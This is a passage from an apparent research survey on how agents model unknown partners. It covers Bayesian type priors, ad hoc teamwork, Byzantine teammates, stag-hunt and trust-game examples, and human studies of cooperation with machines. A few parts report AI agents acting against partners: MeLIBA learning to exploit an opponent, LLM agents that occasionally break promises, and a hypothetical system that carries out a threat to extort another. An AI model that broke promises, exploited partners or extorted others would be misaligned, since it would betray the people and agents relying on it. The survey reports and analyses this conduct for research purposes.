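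One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it as the model assumes. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of participants in the teaching condition better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those in the other condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. That fall is too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the model in unidentified ways. A model that predicted people's actions better did not help the pedagogic robot infer their goals.

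*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) discusses the result alongside a finding by Skalse and Abate that a learner that assumes people act optimally is not robust to any error in its model, while one that assumes they choose noisily tolerates quite a range of errors. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) returns to the pedagogic robot. It starts with a person who ignores the robot, builds up to a robot that expects to be taught, and proves that for a certain class of problems no further layers of reasoning are needed to reach an optimal equilibrium. However, a person who isn't teaching is not following her part of that equilibrium.

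Milli and Dragan suggested making robots easier to teach. The robot in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) does this by noticing when its teacher has an outdated idea of what it knows, and telling them. For example, the teacher may not realise that the robot has already learned to put the mug behind the plate. In tests with people, the robot ended up with a better grasp of the goal when it gave teachers this information than when it didn't. The robot still relies on the teacher's goodwill, but the teacher no longer has to guess what it has learned.

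### Allies who play differently

Knowing that an agent is an ally isn't enough to predict what it will do. Carroll and colleagues explain why overestimating an agent's skill does more harm when the agent is a partner than when it is an opponent. In their example of a competitive game, an agent plans for the opponent's best reply and expects a score of 3, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In their cooperative example, the agent expects its partner to help it reach 8, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

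Some of Carroll and colleagues' cooking agents had trained only with copies of themselves or with a small population of similar agents, and so had learned to act as if their partner would behave like them. Others had trained with a simple program that imitated people, built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. The researchers recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with this program scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. The overall advantage was statistically significant against both alternatives (p = .01 against agents trained with copies of themselves).

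The other agents failed because they coordinated poorly, not because of their motives. In one kitchen with two pots, an agent used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents expected everyone to walk in the same direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Littman's Friend rule has the same weakness because it assumes that the pair will find the best joint action without specifying how.

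Some participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way instead of acting as allies, and Carroll and colleagues suspected that they were trying to find out what would make it fail. The main results exclude those games. With them included, the advantage over agents trained with copies of themselves was not quite statistically significant (p = .06).

These were 2019 agents, and later ones cope better with unfamiliar partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) deals with partners who have preferences of their own. In its example, a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, and an agent trained only with partners who maximise the score adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. The proposed remedy is to train with partners whose preferences vary, including some that lower the score. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023)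 trained agents to handle many conventions and tested four of the agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. One, called CoMeDi, scored higher with these people than an expert human partner did (p = .045). *CooT* (2025) presents an agent that adapts to a new partner during play. All of these methods still assume that the partner is on the same side, but not that it will play in one particular way.

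### Believing in an ally and exploiting it

A modeller who correctly believes that the other agent will cooperate may still defect. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a player gets the highest payoff by defecting against a cooperator. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested whether people exploit cooperative machines in this way.

In the study's trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then reciprocate, which gives each player 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Among second players, 79% expected a human partner to trust them and 83% expected a machine to. But when the first player trusted them, 75% reciprocated with a person and only 34% with a machine.

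In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) later repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. The table gives the percentage of participants who cooperated.

| Game | Country | With a person | With a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player | Japan | 66% | 56% |
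| Prisoner's dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Stag hunt | United States | 86% | 80% |

The stag hunt result suggests that the Americans wanted money and had no particular wish to beat a machine. Abandoning a partner who hunts stag would have lost them points, and they cooperated with machines about as often as with people (the difference was not significant). In four further experiments in the original study, participants were given different descriptions of the machine, including one in which it earned money for an institution, and they still exploited it in the trust game.

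Neither difference in Japan was statistically significant, although the trust game figures do not rule out a small effect. Japanese participants who had exploited a machine also felt more guilt than Americans who had done so, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. The degree to which people exploit a trusting machine therefore varies between countries.

In the American trust game, a machine that assumed people were allies would have lost points by trusting them. If it expected people to treat it as they treat each other, it would expect to get 70 × 0.75, or about 53 points, from trusting them. It would actually get 70 × 0.34, or about 24, less than the 30 it could have had by stopping.

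Making an agent more obviously kind doesn't solve the problem. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play prisoner's dilemmas after exchanging messages with their partner, which was either a person or an LLM agent. Participants rated the agents that always cooperated as more trustworthy than human partners, but cooperated with them less than with humans. Only agents instructed to balance their own interests against the common good got as much cooperation as people did. These agents usually cooperated but occasionally broke a promise. The experiment doesn't establish that breaking promises helped, because the agents also talked differently and participants' expectations of what other people would do varied with the type of agent.

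Selfishness may not fully explain how people treat AI partners. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that in all five games tested, including one purely about coordination, people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI.

### Trust in small amounts

A modeller can respond to all this by trusting a little at a time. In the trust game, a first player who must stake everything at once should trust only if the chance of reciprocation is above 3/7, or about 43%. Suppose instead that the same two players meet ten times, with a tenth of the stakes each time, and that the first player trusts until the second fails to reciprocate, then never trusts again.

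| Second player | First player's total if it trusts until let down | First player's total if it never trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Always reciprocates | 70 | 30 |
| Takes everything at the first chance | 27 | 30 |
| Reciprocates nine times, then takes everything | 63 | 30 |

The most that the first player can lose is 3 points, whatever the stranger does, so trusting is worthwhile if there is more than about a 7% chance that the stranger always reciprocates. Splitting the stakes also gives a selfish stranger a reason to behave. Taking everything at the first chance earns the second player 37 points, while reciprocating until the last game earns 73. (Two perfectly selfish players who both reasoned backwards from the tenth game would never begin, because the second would cheat in the last game, and so the first would not trust it there, and so on back to the start.)

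The limit of 3 depends on keeping the stakes equal. If the first player raised them as its confidence grew, an enemy could pose as a friend until the stakes were high enough to make betrayal worthwhile. The method also requires the players to meet more than once, so it would not work in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, where people faced each partner only once.

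## The case for spreading belief over several types

A modeller that assumes one type, whether adversary, oblivious agent or ally, in effect gives that type a probability of 1 and the others zero. Evidence can't change its mind, because Bayes' rule never raises a prior of zero. A modeller that gives every type some probability can be cautious with a stranger who is probably hostile, take risks with one who is probably friendly, and revise its opinion as the stranger acts.

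### The stag hunt with three types

Suppose the modeller assigns a probability of 0.5 to an ally who always hunts stag, 0.3 to an oblivious agent who tosses a fair coin, and 0.2 to an adversary who always hunts hare. The chance that the stranger hunts stag is then 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.65. Hunting stag is worth 4 × 0.65, or 2.6, on average, so the modeller hunts hare for a guaranteed 3, even though an ally is the likeliest type.

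If the stranger hunts stag in that first round, the modeller can rule out the adversary. The ally's probability rises to 0.5/0.65, or 0.77, and the coin-tosser's falls to 0.23. The chance that the stranger hunts stag again is now about 0.885, so hunting stag is worth about 3.54, and the modeller switches to it.

The modeller switches at the same threshold as before, a 3/4 chance of a stag. With these types, that chance is the probability that the other agent is an ally plus half the probability that it is a coin-tosser. Modellers with different priors can therefore act differently on the same evidence.

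| Prior (ally, oblivious, adversary) | Value of stag at first | First move | Value of stag after seeing one stag | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.20 | Stag | 3.75 | Stag |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.60 | Hare | 3.54 | Stag |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.60 | Hare | 2.50 | Hare |

Once the stranger has hunted stag, the modeller can rule out the adversary and should hunt stag too if an ally is more likely than a coin-tosser. Each further time the stranger hunts stag, the coin-tosser's weight halves relative to the ally's, so the modeller in the last row needs to see the stranger hunt stag three consecutive times before doing the same.

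Over ten rounds, a modeller with the middle prior averages 34.2 if strangers do come in those proportions. Always hunting hare would earn 30, and always hunting stag 26. But fictitious play, which starts with hare and needs no prior, would average 34.1 with the same strangers. A list of types adds little when none of them reacts to the modeller, because counting the stranger's moves works almost as well. It is more useful when the modeller's choice affects what the stranger does next.

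### Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

Albrecht and colleagues study a general algorithm for this purpose, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). It combines Harsanyi's types with Richard Bellman's planning method, which values an action by its immediate payoff plus the value of the best choices that can follow. The modeller starts with a list of types and a prior over them, then goes through three steps before each move.

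1. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior probability of each type, given the history of play H.
2. For each of its own actions, a, it calculates an expected payoff. It asks what each type would do next, works out the consequences and weights them by that type's posterior probability.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected payoff, choosing at random if there is a tie.

For a game with one co-player and no changing environment, the second step is

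E(a | H) = Σ over θ of Pr(θ | H) × [Σ over b of π(b | H, θ) × Q(a, b | H)]

Q(a, b | H) = u(a, b) + γ × max over a′ of E(a′ | H, a, b)

Here b is the co-player's action, π(b | H, θ) is the probability that type θ would take it, u is the modeller's payoff and γ is a discount on future payoffs. The second line refers back to the first, with the latest pair of actions added to the history, so the modeller accounts for how its beliefs will change by the next round.

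The number of rounds a modeller looks ahead can change its choice. Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma both players have cooperated so far. The modeller assigns a probability of 0.6 to Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, and 0.4 to an agent that always cooperates. Looking one round ahead, it defects, because defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Looking two rounds ahead, it expects 5 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 7.6 from defecting in both rounds and 3 + 5 = 8 from cooperating now and defecting in the next round, so it cooperates now.

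HBA needs no separate rule for when to experiment. If an action would reveal the stranger's type, its calculated value includes the gain from the better choices the modeller could make afterwards. This works only if the true type is on the list and the modeller looks far enough ahead to use what it learns. Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, because two players with two actions each can produce more than a million histories in ten rounds. Practical versions stop at a fixed depth or sample some of the possible futures.

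The usual form of Bayes' rule also assumes that the stranger's type stays the same throughout. Suppose the only types on the list are one that always hunts stag and one that always hunts hare. Once a stranger has hunted both, each type has a probability of zero and the posterior is undefined. Albrecht and colleagues consider adding the probabilities that each type assigned to the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This can track a stranger who switches types, but it handles other cases badly. For example, suppose the prior is even between an ally who always hunts stag and a coin-tosser. Each stag hunt adds 1 to the ally's total and 1/2 to the coin-tosser's, so the ally's probability never rises above 2/3, however many times the stranger hunts stag.

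### Ad hoc teamwork

HBA is used mainly for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must work with partners it has never met, without agreeing on a plan beforehand. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the problem to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and its formal definition to Peter Stone and colleagues in 2010. Early ad hoc teamwork systems chased prey and gathered food in grid worlds, and HBA also played simple matrix games against people.

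*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the standard assumptions of ad hoc teamwork: the agent has not coordinated with its teammates before, it can't control them, and they behave collaboratively. Most work in the field therefore spreads belief over different kinds of ally. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) objects that nearly all existing research gives the whole team a single reward, whereas people in ordinary settings have goals that overlap only partly. An agent in such a setting must also judge whether the others are potential partners at all.

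Recent systems combine lists of types with language models. *ReCollab* (2025) uses a language model to classify a partner's type from its behaviour in the Overcooked kitchen, then selects a response trained for that type. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026) instead keeps an exact posterior over a fixed library of personas. When the evidence is weak, acting on the most likely type alone can lower the expected payoff. In the stag hunt with the middle prior, a modeller that did this would hunt stag at once, for an expected payoff of 2.6, when it could have had 3.

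*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to the skill a teammate is currently using. Before weighing the teammate's latest actions, its agent accounts for the chance that the teammate has switched skills.

A list of types can also become too long to manage. A coin-tosser might hunt stag with any probability from 0 to 1, and listing a hundred versions means storing and running a hundred nearly identical programs. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, keep one copy of each type with a running estimate of its unknown parameters. In their foraging experiments, updating the estimate for just one type after each observation was often enough for good performance. A bad early estimate could still rule out the true type, so they never assign an action zero probability under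 a type if some values of its parameters would make that action possible.

### Types that have beliefs about the modeller

HBA treats a type as a black box, so it can include agents that reason about the modeller, but someone has to write that reasoning into the type. Interactive partially observable Markov decision processes (I-POMDPs), which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, represent that reasoning explicitly. An ordinary POMDP describes an agent that plans with only noisy signals about the state of the world. In an I-POMDP, the unknown state also includes the other agent's type, which can contain beliefs about the world and about the modeller.

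This brings back the regress that Harsanyi had avoided, since the other agent's beliefs may concern the modeller's beliefs about it. In practice, researchers stop after a fixed number of levels. A level-0 agent treats everyone else as noise in its environment, a level-1 agent models the others as level 0, and so on. If each level allows ten possible models of the agent below, a level-3 modeller has to consider 1,000 chains of reasoning and solve planning problems for the agents in each. Albrecht and colleagues assume that players can see the state and each other's actions, which makes HBA less general than an I-POMDP, but it needs much less computation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the infinite hierarchy is mathematically well defined but that no program can represent it, so any finite model has to cut it off somewhere.

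The number of levels a modeller reasons through may matter less than what it assumes at the bottom level, because adding levels does not correct that assumption. Suppose a level-0 hunter in a stag hunt expects the other hunter to choose by coin toss, and so hunts hare. A hunter who expects to meet someone like him also hunts hare, and so does every hunter at higher levels. If the level-0 hunter instead expected the other to hunt stag nine times in ten, he would hunt stag, and so would every hunter above him.

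### Teammates who may have turned hostile

Spreading belief over types is particularly useful for a team that consists mostly of allies but may contain a traitor. Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it fails in an arbitrary and possibly malicious way while still appearing to work. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) represent such failures with types. Each member starts an episode as either a cooperator or an adversary, and an adversary's actions replace those its program would have produced. The other members don't know which of them are adversaries.

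Earlier methods trained the team to do well on average under its prior, as if anyone might be hostile throughout. Li and colleagues instead have each member act on its posterior:

max over π of Σ over θ of Pr(θ | H) × [min over π̂ of V(π, π̂, θ)]

Here θ specifies who is hostile, π is the cooperative members' strategy, π̂ is the adversary's, and V is the team's expected reward. The formula combines two of the views of strangers by using probabilities for who is hostile and assuming that a hostile member will try to minimise the team's expected reward. Li and colleagues prove that, given enough time, acting on the posterior does at least as well as acting on the prior against the worst adversary, provided the prior gave every possible type some probability.

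A member can't apply Bayes' rule directly during play because it doesn't know the others' strategies. Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to use a member's own observations to estimate who was hostile. They tested the method on a repeated matrix game, a food-gathering task and a small battle in the video game StarCraft II, where four soldiers faced three enemies until one of the four became hostile. In each task they attacked every member separately, with five training runs.

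The method came close to the best achievable reward against an adversary trained to do as much damage as possible, and matched a version that was given the adversary's identity. With no attack, it did about as well as an ordinary cooperative method. Over a wider range of problems, including random teammates and corrupted observations, its average reward was higher than the baselines' by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in the food-gathering task and 25.45% in StarCraft.

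Agents without a posterior can mistake an adversary for an ally. In one battle, for example, two wounded soldiers retreated when an adversary moved forward, as though an ally were coming to cover them. This exposed a badly wounded teammate, whom the enemy killed. However, the experiments allowed only one traitor, which was hostile for the whole episode. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 extension by Andi Nika and colleagues to several corrupted agents and to games in which interests differ.

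Sun and Wang don't use a prior. In their model, a fixed group of hidden traitors sees the team's planned action and can change its own part before the team carries it out. The team sees only its plan and the result. They prove that no learning method can guarantee that the team will find a safe plan. Suppose the team has two plans that always succeed, and a traitor could ruin one of them but never does. Nothing the team observes reveals which plan is vulnerable, so it may keep choosing that one indefinitely. But if the traitors always do as much damage as they can, the team can learn, and its total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. A prior doesn't solve the problem, because a Bayesian team would also have to guess which plan was vulnerable.

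An agent's motive can be just as hard to observe. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes language-model agents that follow the rules but make mistakes from agents that deliberately break the rules, and assumes that the rest of the team can't tell which is which.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) put a traitor into a four-player stag hunt among language models from 2024. Each player got a payoff of 10 if all four hunted stag, 3 for hunting hare, and nothing for hunting stag when anyone else hunted hare. The traitor always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. The others hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek permanently stopped hunting stag in every trial, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying. The models that stopped averaged 2.42 a round, compared with 0.45 for those that persisted.

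Giving up was right against this traitor, but not against every type. In another condition the traitor hunted hare only half the time. If the other three had all kept hunting stag, each would have averaged 5 a round. Instead, by the fifth round they were hunting stag only 48% of the time, and they averaged 2.37, less than the 3 they could have got by hunting hare. A sensible response to betrayal depends on how often the traitor is likely to betray again, so it also depends on which types of traitor the modeller considers.

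### Where the prior comes from

Albrecht and colleagues give three sources for a list of types: experts can write it, a program can generate it from the problem description, or a learning algorithm can extract it from records of past behaviour. None of these automatically supplies the right probabilities. Records show how common each type used to be, which helps only if new agents come from a similar population. Albrecht and colleagues also tested how much a poor prior reduces performance over a long match.

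Another approach is to learn from a population of partners. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called MeLIBA, which trains an agent with partners drawn at random from a population that serves as its prior. One neural network learns to predict the partner's future actions from the history of play. It estimates the partner's permanent character and current mental state, and how uncertain those estimates are. A second network uses the estimates and their uncertainty to choose actions. Because the agent learns to approximate Bayesian updating and planning during training, it doesn't have to search a tree of possible futures during play.

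Zintgraf and colleagues first tried it on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 8 and the other gets 0. Both get 1 if they swerve and −1 if neither does. MeLIBA's opponent swerved only after MeLIBA had swerved once, twice or three times in a row, depending on its type. MeLIBA learned to swerve until the opponent did, which revealed the type. From then on it swerved just often enough to make the opponent swerve again, and went straight each time it did. A good posterior had made it better at exploitation. (The Bayesian Reciprocator, a more recent design, uses beliefs about others to decide whom to cooperate with.)

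In the second test, two agents cooperated to collect coloured coins and take them to matching banks. The partner preferred one colour, preferred the other or alternated between them. Agents with an explicit model of the partner scored about 10. RL², a method with memory but no explicit model, scored 7.7, and an agent that couldn't adapt scored 1.3. The partners came from the same three hand-written types that the agents had met in training, so the test's design guaranteed that the prior was correct.

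*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* treats the partner's identity as a type and the training distribution as the prior. On this reading, developers who train an agent with a population of partners choose a prior, even if they never write down a probability. An agent trained only with allies has a prior that gives adversaries zero probability.

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) use as the prior whichever distribution of partners is worst for the agent, and train the agent against it. They report that this agent copes better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by self-play or fictitious play. The worst-case prior depends on which partners are allowed. In the stag hunt with three types, it consists entirely of adversaries, and the method reduces to maximin.

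A modeller can judge a plan by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best choice, without knowing how common each type is. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) proposes a regret-based method for team games because an opponent may deliberately change how often each type appears. In a single stag hunt, hare can fall 1 short of the best choice and stag 3 short, but a modeller that hunts stag a quarter of the time falls at most 0.75 short on average, whether it meets an ally, a coin-tosser or an adversary. The prior that makes this shortfall largest is three quarters allies and one quarter adversaries, which puts the chance of a stag exactly at the 3/4 threshold. This policy is defensible when the modeller has no idea how common allies are, but if it knows that nine strangers in ten are allies, hunting stag so rarely loses a good deal of payoff.

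### When two systems have different priors

Albrecht and colleagues can drop Harsanyi's assumption that all agents share the same prior because they control only one agent. The assumption is harder to drop when two separately built systems must predict each other, because each may have a reasonable prior and still be badly wrong about the other's prior. This is known as the prior selection problem.

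Suppose one system demands a payment of 40 from another and threatens to do 100 worth of damage to the target if it refuses. The threatener may be committed to carrying out the threat or may be bluffing, and a bluffer would say the same things. The target should pay only if it thinks the chance of commitment is above 0.4.

The threatener's designers expect any sensible target to put that chance at 0.6, so they commit their system to the threat. The target's designers gave their system a prior of 0.2, so it refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat, which leaves the target 100 worse off and may harm the threatener too. This would not have happened if both systems had used the same prior and known it. If the shared prior had been above 0.4, the target would have paid, and if it had been below 0.4, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and not committed itself.

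More evidence may not settle which prior is better, since a commitment of this kind might never have been tested before. The designers could agree in advance on a prior, or on a method for calculating one from data that both systems have seen. Averaging the probabilities that the two systems report would not work, because the target would gain by understating the chance of commitment. Designers willing to coordinate fully might prefer to build a single system, but an agreement covering only the most dangerous disputes could be easier to reach. Such an agreement would prevent threats from being carried out by mistake, but it would not protect the target from extortion, because with a shared prior above 0.4 the target pays 40 even to a bluffer.

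## Whether evidence corrects a wrong prior

If a modeller only needs to predict another agent, experience can correct a poor prior. Suppose the agent follows a fixed, deterministic rule to which the modeller gave a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. Each time the agent does something the modeller thought less than 50 per cent likely, Bayes' rule more than doubles the probability of the true rule, and nothing the agent does can lower it. Ten such surprises would take that probability above 1, which is impossible, so the modeller can have at most nine, however long the two interact. With a prior of 1 in a million, it can have at most 19.

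A modeller also has to act, though, and its actions affect both what it sees and what the stranger does next.

### A grain of truth

The best-known optimistic result is in Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). In their model, players repeat a game forever. Each starts with its own beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected payoff. The theorem's main condition is that each player's beliefs give positive probability to anything that can happen under the players' actual strategies. A player meets this condition if its prior gives positive probability, however small, to its co-player's actual strategy. Such a prior is said to contain a grain of truth.

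The players must also see each other's actions and know their own payoffs, but they don't need to know anyone else's payoffs or assume that the others are rational. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players' predictions then eventually become arbitrarily accurate, and that play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy.

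*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a family of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The strategy with no set round is the Trigger strategy described earlier. If a player believes its co-player is using a strategy from this family, its best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This best response is also in the family, so two such players each have a grain of truth about the other.

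The theorem therefore applies to them, but it allows two outcomes. Depending on their priors, they either cooperate forever and get 3 a round each, or at some point both start defecting and get 1 a round each from then on. Evidence makes their beliefs fit their play in both cases, including the one that leaves them worse off.

The result also depends on the game being infinite. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that in a long but finite game, the same condition does not guarantee even approximate equilibrium play.

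### What would have happened

Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict what will happen, but not necessarily what would have happened if they had acted differently. A modeller can distinguish Trigger from an agent that always cooperates only by defecting. A modeller that mistakes an unconditional cooperator for Trigger will therefore keep cooperating, predict every move correctly and never discover that it could have earned 5 a round by defecting.

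Even a modeller that experiments may not learn its co-player's type. Albrecht and colleagues describe a co-player that cooperates as long as the modeller does. If the modeller defects, the co-player switches to permanent defection with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. Suppose the modeller thinks the two types equally likely, defects once and triggers the switch. Its probability for the less forgiving type rises to 5/6 and stays there, because both types always defect after the switch. The modeller can then predict every move correctly but can't learn any more about which type it faces.

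In what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, every player's beliefs agree with what it sees and no player wants to change its strategy. Some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria, because a player may hold a false belief about a move that nobody makes. Albrecht and colleagues cite work by Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) showing that players who start with different priors can end up in such an equilibrium.

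### Seventy-eight games

In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) used the HBA algorithm from the previous section to test how much the prior matters when the modeller learns the truth quickly. They used 78 repeated two-player games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The players agree on the best outcome in 21 of the games and disagree in the other 57.

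HBA always had a list of ten types, one of which was the co-player's true type. The researchers generated the types in three ways. Some tried to lead the other player into a particular sequence of moves or follow it there, and a few of these punished any departure. Others were small decision trees that responded to the other player's last three moves, and the rest were small neural networks that could choose at random. There were also three kinds of co-player:

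- a randomly generated type, for 100 rounds
- a fictitious player, which counts HBA's past moves and responds to the totals, for 10,000 rounds
- a more refined fictitious player, which keeps separate counts for each combination of moves in the previous round, also for 10,000 rounds

The study compared ten ways of computing a prior. One gave all the types equal probability, and another gave almost no probability to a randomly chosen half of them. Four favoured types according to the payoffs that would result if HBA played its best against them, using HBA's own payoff, the co-player's, their sum or their product. The last four used the same measures but chose probabilities to limit the loss from planning against the wrong type.

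HBA often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20. Yet the choice of prior affected its long-term payoffs with every class of types, co-players and games, and many of the differences were statistically significant. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors led HBA to make different opening moves. The co-player reacted to those moves, HBA reacted in turn, and the two could settle into a different pattern of play. By the time HBA identified the co-player's type, its early moves had already changed how the co-player would behave.

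The effects look small on average. In three examples the researchers chose as representative, their graphs show payoffs for all ten priors within about 0.1 to 0.2 points of each other, on a scale from 1 to 4. But an average over dozens of games can hide large effects in a few of them, since the opening moves may not matter in many games.

Some priors were consistently better than others. The prior that favoured types from which HBA could earn a lot tended to raise HBA's payoffs. The one that favoured types that would themselves earn a lot raised the co-player's payoffs, the pair's total and the fairness of the split. A prior concentrated on a random half of the types had no consistent effect, so confidence alone did not explain these gains. Albrecht and colleagues compare this to a principle of optimism under uncertainty. HBA initially plays as though the co-player were a favourable type,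 continues as planned if that is right, and detects the error within a few rounds if it is wrong.

HBA planned one, three or five moves ahead, and planning further ahead sometimes reduced the difference the prior made and sometimes increased it. A modeller that plans far enough ahead can detect that it opened badly and choose moves that lead to a better outcome. But one that plans only a very short way ahead may make the same opening move under every prior, because the types on its list differ only in what they do later. Planning a little further takes those differences into account, so the prior begins to affect the modeller's choice.

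### A stag hunt with hidden choices

HBA could observe every move its co-player made. A wrong prior is much harder to correct when the modeller must take a risk to get evidence. Suppose, in the stag hunt, a modeller who hunts hare spends the day in another part of the forest and never learns what the stranger did. Hunting stag reveals the stranger's choice, because the modeller gets 4 if the stranger also hunted stag and 0 if not.

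Take the prior from the previous section: 0.5 for an ally who always hunts stag, 0.3 for an oblivious agent who tosses a coin and 0.2 for an adversary who always hunts hare. In the ordinary game, this modeller hunts hare on the first day, sees an ally hunt stag and joins it on the second. Now it has to pay for the same information. Its first stag hunt is worth 2.6 on average, and the chance that it succeeds is 0.65. After a success, a second stag hunt is worth about 3.54, and after a failure the modeller goes back to hare for 3. Over two days the trial is therefore worth

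2.6 + 0.65 × 3.54 + 0.35 × 3 = 5.95

which is slightly less than the 6 from hunting hare twice. Over three days, hunting stag until the first failure is worth about 9.38, compared with 9 for hare.

A modeller that looks two days ahead will therefore hunt hare on the first day. It learns nothing from this, so it makes the same calculation on the second day and hunts hare again. Over 1,000 days with an ally, it gets 3,000. A modeller with the same prior that looks three days ahead hunts stag on the first day and gets 4,000 over the same match.

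There is a simple formula for what a modeller gains over n days by hunting stag until the first failure, compared with hunting hare throughout:

gain = n × P(ally) − 3 × P(adversary) − 2(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) × P(coin-tosser)

The agent gains 1 a day with an ally and loses 3 once with an adversary. With a coin-tosser, it loses an average of 1 on each day it hunts stag, and it can expect to hunt stag on just under two days, up to and including the first failure.

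| Prior (ally, coin-tosser, adversary) | Fewest days the modeller must look ahead before it will try stag |
|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 21 |
| 0.01, 0.09, 0.9 | 288 |

The table also shows how planning depth can have both of the effects that Albrecht and colleagues found. A modeller that looks two days ahead hunts hare with either the second or the third prior. If it looks three days ahead, the two priors lead to different choices, and if it looks 21 days ahead, both lead it to hunt stag.

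Looking further ahead doesn't help a modeller that cares little about the distant future. Suppose it values each day's payoff at 95 per cent of the previous day's and considers only an ally and an adversary. The extra 1 a day from an ally is then worth 20 in total, so it should risk losing 3 only if it thinks the chance of an ally is above 3/23, or about 13 per cent. A more pessimistic modeller hunts hare forever, which is the best choice given its beliefs and how much it values future payoffs.

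A modeller that wrongly expects an ally hunts stag, gets 0 and learns something from the failure, while one that wrongly expects an adversary avoids the evidence that would change its mind. This is a reason to lean towards optimism when one failed attempt does little harm and many rounds remain. The reason is weaker when a single failure could be ruinous, or when the stranger knows that the modeller tends to be optimistic.

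### Finding what one expects

A pessimistic agent that sees the other player's moves can still provoke the behaviour it expects, and so collect misleading evidence. In 1970 the psychologists Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski reported this pattern among people playing the prisoner's dilemma. Competitive players drew cooperative partners into competing, and so came to see everyone as competitive. Cooperative players, who met both kinds of behaviour, had a more varied view of other people.

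A player's own moves could strongly affect the evidence it gets about its partners. Suppose a player meets ten partners for 100 rounds each. Five of them use tit-for-tat and five always defect. If the player always defects, each tit-for-tat partner cooperates once and then defects 99 times, so the player sees only five acts of cooperation in 1,000 moves. If it used tit-for-tat itself, it would see 500.

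The competitive player has counted correctly, but like fictitious play it wrongly treats the counts as a fact about its partners, when they partly reflect the partners' responses to its own behaviour. A modeller with tit-for-tat among its types could tell the two groups apart after the first round because, unlike a constant defector, tit-for-tat starts by cooperating.

Competitive people might expect competition because they provoke it in others, or because they assume that others resemble them. In the second case, the belief comes before the experience. Asking people what they expect before their first game, and again after several partners, would help separate the two explanations.

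### Dogmatic priors

A modeller can hold a false belief forever, even if its prior includes the truth and it can plan without limit. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate and maximises its expected reward. They showed that for any rule of behaviour a computer could follow, there is a prior that makes AIXI obey the rule as long as it expects the rule to bring more than some tiny reward.

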